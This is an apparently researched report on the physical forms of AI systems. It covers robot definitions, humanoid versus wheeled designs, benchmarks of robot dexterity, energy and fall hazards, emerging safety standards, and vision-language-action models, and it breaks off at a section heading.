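# The physical forms of advanced AI, and how robot fiction shapes expectations of its risks

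## What counts as a body for an AI system

Films usually give advanced artificial intelligence (AI) the body of an android, a human-shaped machine that walks, talks and has its mind in its head. Most of the machines that AI runs today look different. They include driverless cars, drones, robot arms bolted to factory floors, wheeled carriers in warehouses, and heating and cooling systems in large buildings. Many of the most capable AI systems have no moving parts of their own and run on racks of computers in a data centre, connected to the internet.

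### The parts of a machine that acts

An AI system is software that perceives, predicts or decides using methods largely learned from data, rather than rules written entirely by hand. Its body is the set of sensors and actuators through which it perceives and changes the physical world. A sensor turns a physical quantity such as light, temperature or pressure into a signal. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or switch, turns a command into a physical effect. A controller reads the sensors' signals and issues commands to the actuators. A robot is a programmable machine that senses and acts physically with some autonomy.

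A cheap robot vacuum cleaner has a switch behind the front bumper, two powered wheels and a small processor. When the bumper touches a chair leg, the switch closes and changes the voltage at one of the processor's inputs. The processor checks that input many times a second, so it soon detects the change and applies a rule to stop, back up, turn and drive on. It reverses the current to the wheel motors, and the cleaner backs away. This movement changes the next reading, and the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting begins again. If a wheel slips and the turn falls short, the bumper hits the chair leg a second time and the processor applies the rule again.

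This cleaner has no learned components, so it is a robot without an AI system. If it had a camera and a neural network trained on pictures of cables and socks, an AI system would make its decisions, and the same wheels would be part of that system's body.

Bodies differ in how often they need new commands. A three-second delay only slows a robot vacuum cleaner down, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models from Anthropic and other companies could control a range of simulated robots and one real one. According to the paper, controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

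### Where the computation runs, where the sensors are, where the effects occur

Real machines often keep their computer, sensors and moving parts in separate places, whereas an android carries them all in one body. A warehouse, for example, can steer its robotic carriers with ceiling cameras and a server in a back room. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT researcher Phillip Isola (2026) describes a more thorough separation, in which a large language model in the cloud controls any robot with an internet connection. The robot sends its sensor data to the model, which sends back actuator commands. The robot needs no new chips or motors, only software that gives the model access to its sensors and actuators. Isola adds that the same access could let in hackers.

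Delay limits this arrangement, though distance causes the smaller part of it. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. That hardly matters for an arm that stacks boxes, but it would use up most of the 12 milliseconds a legged robot has between commands. This is a good reason to keep balance control on the robot, however fast the models become.

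The model's own thinking time causes far more delay. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Robocurve, an independent tester of robots, had OpenAI's model Astra stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. The testers then let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a fresh response each time. The same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes.

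Some models are also too large to run on the robots they control. Astra is far too large, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, and a robot under its control would probably still need a small local model in case the connection failed. A likely arrangement is therefore a slow, knowledgeable model in a data centre and a fast, narrow controller in the robot.

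Destroying a remotely controlled robot arm does not stop the AI system, because the model runs in a data centre and is still able to control another arm. Shutting down the data centre halts every machine that depends on it. In a film, by contrast, the hero ends the threat by destroying the android.

### A weak and a strong sense of embodiment

In a weak sense, a system is "embodied" if it has any physical inputs and outputs. In a strong sense, the body shapes the system's intelligence, or intelligence cannot arise without a body.

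Rodney Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) is a standard source for the strong sense. AI researchers at the time mostly wrote programs that manipulated symbols and assumed they could add cameras and motors later. Brooks instead built mobile robots from the bottom up, using a "subsumption architecture" that stacks simple behaviours in layers. Each layer links sensors directly to motors. A low layer avoids obstacles, a higher one wanders, and an even higher one heads for a goal, overriding the layers beneath it when necessary. No layer keeps a full internal map, because the robot can look at the world again. In 1991 Brooks added that human intelligence evolved from abilities that other animals share, so studying those abilities may show how higher thought is organised.

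Cognitive scientists have given "embodiment" at least six meanings. The loosest requires only that a system and its surroundings affect each other. Others variously require a history of such interaction, a physical body, a body shaped like an organism's, a living body, or a place in a social world. In *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, Riegler (2002) complained that nobody seemed able to define the term without including trivial cases.

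Recent language models count against the claim that intelligence requires a body. They learned mainly from text and images, yet Berman and colleagues found that a general chat model with no robotics training could, on a good run, write its own tools and walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. A defender of the claim can reply that people with bodies produced the text and images, so the models learned from bodily experience secondhand. This reply has some force, but accepting it means giving up the claim that each intelligent system needs a body of its own. The more modest claim, that a body shapes what a system learns to do well, is easier to defend. Brooks argued in 2025 that today's humanoid robots will not learn dexterity, despite the money being spent on training them.

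From here on, this report uses "body" in the weak sense. The risks of an AI system depend on what it can sense and alter, and a system can alter a great deal through equipment that played no part in forming its intelligence.

### What the robotics industry counts as a robot

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy means performing intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. An industrial robot is a jointed or sliding mechanism used for automation in an industrial setting. It is automatically controlled, can be reprogrammed by its users, and moves in at least three axes. It may be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. A service robot performs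 useful tasks for people or equipment, and medical robots are a separate class. A machine such as a remote-controlled arm, which uses robot technology but lacks a required feature, is a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body that counts the world's robots, follows these definitions with some changes. *World Robotics 2025*, its yearbook on service robots (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), classes a service robot as professional if its operator needs training and as consumer if anyone can run it. The IFR does not count a guided vehicle that follows a marked path as a robot, because the vehicle cannot choose its own route. It counts an arm on a wheeled platform twice, the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

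The federation also leaves out military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles and most drones. It excludes the first two because of whom it represents, not because of how the machines work. Although its totals are a sound guide to the robotics industry, they are a poor guide to the bodies available to AI because they omit autonomous weapons and driverless taxis.

The IFR classes a robot as humanoid if it has a human-like appearance and operates autonomously in an environment designed for humans, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. A humanoid doesn't need legs, so Reflex, a two-metre machine in Brooklyn with jointed arms, pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal, qualifies. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* also describes it as a humanoid.

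None of these definitions includes learning, so a welding arm that repeats one programmed path all day counts as an industrial robot. Epoch AI, a research institute, excluded the large majority of deployed industrial robots from its 2026 review of autonomous robots because they follow scripted or teleoperated routines. Most factory robots are therefore not bodies for an AI system. AI also controls plenty of equipment that is not a robot, such as a building's ventilation.

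### Four test cases

| Case | Computation | Sensors | Effects | Robot in ISO's terms? | Body for an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | In the unit on the wall | In the same unit | At the boiler | No | Only if its software learns |
| Driverless car | Mostly in the car | On the car | On the road | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot that pays a person to do an errand | In a data centre | None of its own | Wherever the person goes | No | No |
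| Model that moves an arm 1,000 km away | In a data centre | At the arm | At the arm | Yes, if no person steers | Yes |

A thermostat is the kind of trivial case that troubled Riegler. It senses, decides and acts, but it is not a robot under ISO's definition because it does not travel or handle anything. A plain thermostat is not an AI system either. Once its software learns a household's habits from data, it does have a body in the weak sense, consisting of a temperature sensor and a switch. The same kind of switch can control a boiler or a substation, so this use of "body" is harmless only as long as nobody treats having one as a measure of power.

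ISO and the IFR differ on driverless cars. ISO lists transporting people among the tasks of professional service robots, but the IFR assigns such cars to the automotive industry and does not count them.

The chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose it hires someone online to collect a parcel and send back a photograph. The chatbot has changed the physical world by having the parcel moved, and it learns something about that world from the photograph. The hired person serves as an actuator and a sensor but isn't part of a machine, because a person can misread the request, ask what it is for, or refuse. It makes more sense to say that the chatbot has physical effects without a body, a distinction that matters when considering harm done through hired people.

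The distant arm is a teleoperated device, not a robot, when a person controls it, but it qualifies as a robot when a model does, because it then performs its task without human intervention. ISO's definition also counts the control system as part of the robot, so on a literal reading this robot includes both the arm and the model 1,000 kilometres away, and it shares that controller with every other machine the model is running.

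### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. Like Brooks, he argued from evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to perfect sensing and movement, while people have had perhaps less than 100,000 years to practise abstract thought. Reasoning feels harder than picking up a cup because humans are new to reasoning and unaware of the work their brains do to pick up the cup.

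*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an AI as Normal Technology essay that quotes these passages, objects that nobody has tested the claim. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare their difficulty for people and for computers. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are the ones where people and computers differ. They ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out produces a negative correlation between human and computer difficulty, even if there is none across all tasks. The essay also points out that the reasoning programs Moravec praised worked only in closed worlds with fully stated rules.

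The objection counts against treating the paradox as a law, but it doesn't settle whether movement is the harder problem in 2026. The answer differs for legs and hands. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. The best time a year earlier was over 20 seconds. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) discusses that result alongside 15 household tasks, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, that the roboticist Benjie Holson listed in September 2025. The company Physical Intelligence demonstrated 10 of them within three and a half months, far sooner than Holson expected. He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. But the robot succeeded only 52% of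 the time, took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task, and needed 176 demonstrations to learn to turn a sock inside out.

A better explanation than evolution is that some skills are easier to practise in simulation. A robot can rehearse a run or a backflip many times on a virtual floor, and a real floor behaves much the same. Pillows, crisp packets and glasses of water each respond differently to a grip, and simulators model those differences badly. Touch is also an obstacle. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, and although some companies have fitted thousands into a robotic fingertip, none has made them durable enough for heavy use. Walking around a building is not quite solved either. One expert answered "Not reliably" when asked whether robots could manage stairs and doors for Quanta Magazine's *Why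 Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (March 2026).

General language models show the same unevenness. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them write code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it upright. All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, excelled at the toy piano and the abacus and completed 61 of its 100 trials. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked a total of five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* used a different set of simulated tasks and found that an earlier version of Astra was excellent at tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest number, but poor at those that required precision. The strongest specialised robot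 models showed the opposite pattern.

Moravec's observation still describes hands fairly well and legs much less well, but it is a weak basis for predicting that hands will stay difficult. Researchers used to cite computer vision as a standard example of the paradox, but stopped after deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012. This autumn, Robocurve recorded a similarly abrupt jump on one simple task, placing a block in a bowl. Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time, and the first Astra succeeded 95% of the time.

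## The argument that general-purpose robots should be human-shaped

A welding arm in a car factory does one job for years. Companies that build humanoids want a general-purpose robot, which does many different tasks with one body, and they argue that this body should resemble a person's. Their argument has four premises:

1. People built workplaces, homes and tools to fit the human body, so a robot of the same shape can use them as they are.
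2. Making one general body in large numbers costs less than making many special ones.
3. Films of people at work can train a robot whose body moves as theirs do.
4. People accept a familiar shape more easily than a strange one.

Versions of all four appear in *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) by RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological change. RethinkX grants that a cart moves boxes more efficiently than legs do and that a fixed arm welds car frames better than any humanoid could. Its claim covers roughly the next decade, while the AI in robots is immature and buildings stay as they are. To refute it, an opponent has to show that a premise is false or supports some other body equally well, not just that legs waste energy.

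### Stairs, doors and desks

A specialised robot usually needs changes to its surroundings, such as marked floors or new shelving, and these changes are slow and expensive. RethinkX argues that a humanoid could walk into a factory and use the staircases, vehicles, tools and control panels already there. Pointers Gone Wild's *Yes, We Do Want Humanoid Robots*, a blog post by a programmer who wants help with chores, gives more everyday examples. A wheeled robot probably can't climb into a taxi to get to a repair shop, and it would struggle to plug in a cable under a desk.

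An obvious objection to human-shaped robots is that buildings could be adapted for wheels instead. The roboticist Laurel Riek, whose view appears in BBC Science Focus' *It isn’t always the best idea to design robots*, would rather spend the money on making buildings more accessible to wheelchairs, walkers and pushchairs. A simple robot on wheels can go wherever a wheelchair can, and the changes would also help people who use wheelchairs. Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), Epoch AI's review of robot capabilities, describes autonomous wheelchairs that already carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, and wheeled carriers that find their way around multi-storey hospitals.

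Private houses are harder to adapt for wheeled robots. A ramp at the front door does not get a robot upstairs, and refitting millions of houses would take longer than building a robot that climbs. But the premise combines two separate needs. To use door handles, shelves, tools and switches, a robot needs arms with roughly human reach and some kind of gripper. It needs legs only for steps, kerbs and rough ground. Arms on a wheeled base are enough in any building with level floors and a lift, so the premise makes a strong case for arms but a much narrower one for legs.

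### One product or many

Figure, an American maker of humanoids, presents a choice in its *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI* between millions of types of robot, each with its own task, and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. The company expects high-volume manufacturing to lower the humanoid's price, and it measures progress by the full cost of an hour's operation. RethinkX adds that people specialise because a new occupation takes months or years to learn, whereas a robot could change occupation with a software update and work in a factory one day and a kitchen the next.

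Moulin (2025), in *Beyond the humanoid hype*, argues against this using the example of a dishwasher, a single-purpose machine that costs about $1,000 and washes dishes faster than any humanoid at a sink. Humanoids cost between $50,000 and $250,000 when he wrote, because every extra joint, sensor and motor adds to the price. Even if Tesla built a humanoid that matched a warehouse worker's speed at a lower cost, he argues, a firm that wanted to go faster still would have to redesign the process and would end up buying specialised machines. Moulin runs Exotec, which sells specialised warehouse robots, so he has as much commercial interest in the question as Figure does.

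The dishwasher example supports specialised machines better in warehouses than in homes. Every specialised machine needs its own design, production line and spare parts. Dishwashers have enough buyers to cover those costs, but a machine that only strips beds or only waters plants probably never will. Someone also has to load the dishwasher, and a humanoid could do that. Figure's robot has put in the dishes, added detergent and started the wash.

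Prices have also changed. Rivière and Denain list Neo, a home humanoid from the company 1X, at $20,000 and the Unitree G1, a small Chinese model, at $13,500. At $20,000, a humanoid costs as much as twenty $1,000 appliances, so it has to justify its price by doing chores that no appliance does. No robot on sale can yet fold laundry and clean with better than 90% reliability, but the review estimates that a robot that did so would find a large market at about that price. An American household that pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover the $20,000 in a little over two years by using the robot instead.

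Even if mass production makes a common body cheaper, that body need not be human-shaped. A factory could make wheeled bases with two arms in equally large numbers. Pointers Gone Wild argues that using wheels might save only 20% of the cost, because the robot still needs batteries, cameras, a computer and arms, and that this is too little to justify losing the ability to climb stairs. The 20% figure is assumed for the sake of argument, and the objection matters only to buyers who have stairs. If one AI model can also run several kinds of body, sharing the model may matter more than sharing the body.

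### Films of people, and what they leave out

Today's learning methods need a lot of data, and video of people is plentiful. According to Pointers Gone Wild, users upload about 82 years of video to YouTube every day. A robot can copy people most easily if it has the same limbs in the same places, so a humanoid should learn to use a leaf blower from video more easily than a six-legged machine would. The robotics company Figure has announced that it will train its robots on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up.

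Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who built layered, map-free robots in the 1980s, attacked this plan in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025. He argues that in machine learning's three great successes, speech, images and text, engineers first put the raw data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same pattern everywhere in the picture, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models break text into common fragments and place each one relative to the others according to how it is used. All this work drew on long experience of recording and transmitting sounds, pictures and writing, but nobody has a comparable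 way to record, store and play back touch.

Hands depend heavily on touch. The hand has 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. The four kinds of receptor differ in how quickly they adapt to pressure and how large an area they cover. Muscles and tendons also signal stretch and force. Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

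Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings directly into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The match films show how much practised hands rely on touch, but the woman in them had lost her sense of touch only for the experiment, so they don't show that a machine trained without touch from the start must fail. One reader of the essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands. He gave the example of reaching into a bag's inside pocket, telling several unseen objects apart and pulling out the right one, a task in which a camera is little help.

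### Holson's humanoid Olympics

To show how far robots had to go, Brooks cited the 15 household tasks that Benjie Holson had just proposed as a "humanoid Olympics". The two men work together at Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. Holson divided the tasks into five events, each with bronze, silver and gold medals. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) included films of the company's robots doing most of the tasks.

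| Event | Tasks the robots did | Gold task they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full body | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | None |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out; fold an inside-out T-shirt | Hang an inside-out dress shirt |
| Basic tools | Use a key; make a peanut butter sandwich; clean a window | None |
| Fingertips | Pick up mock dog mess with a bag | Peel an orange by hand |
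| Slippery when wet | Wash a greasy pan; clean peanut butter off the fingers; wipe a counter | None |

One robot also broke the rules by peeling the orange with a metal tool, which is probably why Scientific American counted 11 successes rather than ten.

These robots were arms with simple grippers, some fixed in place and some on a mobile base, rather than humanoids with legs. When Holson visited the company, he learned that they also had no force sensors, which he had assumed they would need to use a key and spread peanut butter. A camera on the wrist showed the rubber on the fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model estimated the force from the images. The images gave the model much of the information that Brooks thought only touch could supply.

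The company started with a model already trained on many robot tasks and added less than nine hours of new demonstrations for most of the Olympic tasks. This model had a 52% success rate and got 72% of the way through the tasks on average. An ordinary vision-and-language model with no robot training, given the same demonstrations, completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average.

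Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicts that "deployable dexterity" will remain pathetic compared with human hands beyond 2036. His forecast is about usable products, and a robot that fails almost half the time is no use to a customer. Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. He warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robots in the films fail, and that each step towards coping with such changes seems to take ten times as much data. The best counterexample to Brooks from a working factory is CATL, a Chinese battery maker that uses humanoids to plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs. Rivière and Denain report its claim of human speed and 99% reliability, which is impressive but covers only one task in one factory.

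Brooks's narrower claim that vision can't replace touch has weakened, though he may still be right about reaching into bags. The industry also isn't relying on vision alone. Figure's robots now have a camera in each palm and force sensors throughout the body, according to the Free Press Journal.

The results of Holson's Olympics also weaken the third premise. The robot arms learned from data that people produced by operating them remotely, so they needed neither a human shape nor films of human hands. The two missing golds do support giving robots more human fingers, because the gripper was too wide for a shirtsleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. But slim fingers would fit on a wheeled robot just as well. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era announced that its robot had peeled an orange with its hands, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool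 (GMT8 Press, *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics*, 2026).

### Whether people prefer a human shape

According to RethinkX, workers would understand a human-shaped robot more easily, and feel more comfortable around it, than one that looked like a crab or had extra arms. General-purpose robots will come as a shock if they arrive quickly, and Pointers Gone Wild argues that a friendly, familiar look would soften that shock.

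People already name their robot vacuum cleaners, however, and many *Star Wars* fans love R2-D2, which is roughly a cylinder on wheels. According to BBC Science Focus, a machine needs only a few cues that people recognise. A full human form can do harm, because it leads people to expect intelligence that the robot lacks. It also invites stereotypes. Researchers at Bielefeld University in Germany showed people the same humanoid with long and with short hair. People thought the long-haired version was better suited to housework and care, and less suited to technical repairs.

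The blog responds that a real R2-D2 would struggle with stairs. That is true, but it repeats the first premise and does not address acceptance. The premise about acceptance is the weakest of the four. Designers can put a head and a friendly voice on a wheeled base, and RethinkX itself expects robots shaped like dogs and mules to come after humanoid ones.

### Which shapes do best at which tasks

Rivière and Denain provide a fairer test than any company's film. For each of 14 tasks, they looked for the best robot of any shape and rated how close the task was to everyday use. The table groups the tasks by rating and lists the main robot bodies used.

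| Rating in February 2026 | Tasks | Main bodies |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking mixed warehouse goods; underwater inspection | Robot arms; submersibles |
| Pilot projects | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food | Wheeled robots, four-legged robots, drones |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | Humanoids, robot arms |
| Severe limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | Humanoids, robot arms, a one-armed wheeled robot |
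| Early research | Cooking simple meals; assembling flat-pack furniture | Robot arms |

No humanoid appears in the top two rows. Vulcan, Amazon's fixed arm, picks items at close to human speed, and roboticists told the reviewers that such warehouse machines succeed more than 99% of the time. The best humanoid result is in sorting packages. In an uncut hour-long video, Figure's robot turned boxes and soft parcels so that a scanner could read their barcodes. It succeeded about 95% of the time but was roughly four times slower than an average worker.

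Shape is only part of the explanation. The tasks that robots do commercially are also simpler, and a warehouse owner can arrange the building around the robot. Moving around takes less precision than handling objects, so a robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. For the harder tasks, Rivière and Denain identify a different obstacle: getting a robot to cope with unfamiliar objects and rooms. Humanoids and fixed pairs of arms both have this problem.

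The review finds that a humanoid is rarely the best shape for industrial work but has the advantage of fitting the space in homes. Moulin, who argues the other side, concedes much the same about homes. Humanoids have improved since February, but experts told Fortune (2026) in August that people still used them mostly for demonstrations, performances and research.

### The energy cost of legs and wheels

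Engineers compare ways of moving by their cost of transport (COT), the energy a machine uses to carry its own weight over a distance:

COT = P / (mgv)

P is the power in watts, m the mass in kilograms, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and v the speed in metres per second. The units cancel, so the figure can be used to compare machines of different sizes. A robot with a cost of transport of 0.5 uses half as much energy to travel one metre as it would take to lift the robot one metre.

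The cleanest comparison puts the same robot on feet and on wheels. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid 1.3 metres tall and weighing 30.7 kilograms, with a wheel in place of each foot. It walks with the wheels laid flat, and turns its ankles to stand them upright when it rolls. At 0.6 metres per second, its cost of transport was 0.998 walking and 0.501 rolling, or about 180 watts on foot and 90 on wheels. For mechanical work alone, the figures were 0.276 and 0.080, a proportionally much wider gap. The rest of the power goes to things such as electronics and heat in the motors, which wheels reduce less.

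Four-legged robots show the same pattern. In a test reported in *WaveForward* (2026), a robot trotted a route on a university campus, then covered it again rolling on casters. It used 91 watt-hours trotting and 41 rolling, a saving of 55%. The paper also reports an 89% drop in cost of transport, but over the same route the two savings should be about equal. The 89% figure probably leaves out some of the robot's energy use, so the watt-hours are the safer guide. In *SWheg* (2022), a four-legged robot that converts to wheels used less power on wheels than on legs at every speed tested, even on grass and pebbles.

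Legged robots don't have to use this much energy. A walking robot called Ranger, whose legs swing largely under their own weight, reached a cost of transport of 0.19, which *Zippy* (2025) reports is lower than that of human walking. *Structural Optimization of Lightweight Bipedal Robot via SERL* (2024) gives 0.762 for the two-legged robot Cassie and 0.718 for the Unitree H1 humanoid, both in simulation and counting only the power at the joints. Brooks attributes the difference to how people and current humanoids are built. People's tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next, while current humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to correct their balance.

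How much this matters depends on the job. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge and wheeled ones for 10 to 20. Wheels therefore make more sense in a warehouse that moves goods all day. A robot that works at a kitchen counter hardly travels, although a two-legged one still needs power to stay upright. The sprint in Beijing showed that speed is no longer an objection to legs. Four legs are steadier than two, but Brooks points out that four-legged robots are wider than people and can't open unfamiliar doors by themselves.

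### What happens when a robot falls

A two-legged robot falls over when its power fails, while one on a broad wheeled base stays upright. The danger of a fall rises steeply with the robot's size, because the energy released is its mass times gravitational acceleration times the height its centre of mass drops, or mgh.

If a 9-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.45 metres above the floor topples, and its centre of mass drops the whole way, the fall releases 9 × 9.81 × 0.45, or about 40 joules. That is like dropping a 10-kilogram weight from 40 centimetres. Doubling the robot's height, width and depth while keeping the materials the same raises its mass 8 times, to 72 kilograms, and its centre of mass to 0.9 metres. The fall then releases 72 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 636 joules, which is 16 times as much. The same 10-kilogram weight would have to drop from six and a half metres to release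 that much energy. A child-sized humanoid that seems harmless is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an adult-sized one would be if it fell.

Brooks gives a factor of 8 for the same doubling, but for a different danger. When a robot stumbles, its motors swing the legs hard to recover its balance. A leg with eight times the mass needs eight times the force to accelerate as quickly, and Brooks estimates that the motors put in at least eight times the energy. If the robot falls anyway, its metal legs are still moving fast and can strike anyone nearby. This energy adds to the energy released by the fall. Neither figure is enough to predict injury, which also depends on padding and on which part of the robot hits whom. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot.

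Industrial robots have a red emergency button that cuts power to the motors, but pressing it on a balancing robot may make the robot fall on the person who pressed it. Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics solved a milder version of this problem for robot arms, with a circuit that used the unpowered motors as brakes so that the arms sank slowly. Brooks wrote in January that nobody has an equivalent for a whole falling robot.

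Many makers are reducing the danger by building lighter robots. But a light robot can't carry much or steady an elderly person getting out of bed, and care of the elderly is one of the main reasons given for the human shape. Another possibility is the "centaur" robot, with arms and a head on a wheeled base, which Holson told Scientific American he prefers. He suspects that humanoid companies hope to make their machines so valuable that society tolerates the risk, as it does with cars.

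### Safety standards for robots that balance

Existing safety standards do not fully cover these robots, according to a project note from BSI, the British standards body. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that must actively balance. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industrial settings.

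A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill part of the gap. According to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Because the definition depends on balance rather than human shape, it includes two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance actively, with any number of arms, but excludes a humanoid on a stable wheeled base.

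The work is at an early stage. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and by June 2026 it had reached a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, describes the timetable in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. Franklin notes that although standards are not laws, companies have little choice about following them once customers or regulators ask for certification.

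Manufacturers may not wait for the standard. In October, Koetsier (2026) wrote in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that humanoids would leave their safety cages within 18 months, or by April 2028, a month before the standard is due. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, a data company, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in the systems they need to learn from rare failures. iMerit sells services of that kind, but the point is sound, since a polished demonstration is little evidence of how a robot will behave around a child, a dog and a half-hidden toy on the same floor.

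Even if it is published on time, the new standard won't cover that floor, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on fitting the robots into particular workplaces, is still to come. China has a much broader plan. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft industry ministry plan to produce those standards by 2028, on subjects from capability testing to safety and ethics. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and far fewer with standards.

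### What "humanoid" may come to mean

The two sides disagree more about the next ten years than about the distant future. RethinkX accepts that a robot in a flat, single-storey warehouse may already be cheaper on wheels, and that specialised shapes may make sense again once robots are plentiful and their AI is mature. Brooks expects the change sooner. He predicts that over the next fifteen years humanoids will get wheels in place of feet, then one, two or three arms, with grippers or suction cups on many of them and cameras in their hands. He thinks people will still call all of these machines humanoid robots long after they have forgotten today's models, just as "flying car" once meant a car that could also fly and now means an electric helicopter that never drives on a road.

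## One AI model in many kinds of body

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is trying to build an AI system that can control many kinds of robot, whereas people arguing over the human shape assume that each system has one body. Its head of robotics, Carolina Parada, says in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that the goal is an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". Such a system would have no body of its own, much as a word processor has no computer of its own. How close anyone has come to building one depends on how much of a robot's skill comes from the model and how much from the machine.

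### From a picture to a movement

Most of this work relies on vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Google researchers built the first one, RT-2, in 2023. They took a language model that could already interpret pictures and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Understanding Robots. In a typical demonstration, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training then adjusts the model until its output for each recorded image comes close to the recorded command.

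Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put the cup on the shelf. The software repeats five steps:

1. It converts the latest camera image and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers.
2. The neural network combines the two lists, so that the word "cup" affects which part of the picture matters most.
3. The network outputs a movement for the gripper. A common format has seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation, and one to open or close the fingers.
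4. A conventional controller works out which joint angles will produce that movement and drives the motors.
5. The camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second. Later models are smaller and faster. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce the commands for one second of movement.

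Producing movements in batches keeps the arm moving smoothly, but the arm is then acting on an observation made before the batch began. If the cup slips halfway through a batch, the remaining commands are wrong. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that designers have to decide when a new observation should replace a movement already under way.

### Slow plans and fast joints

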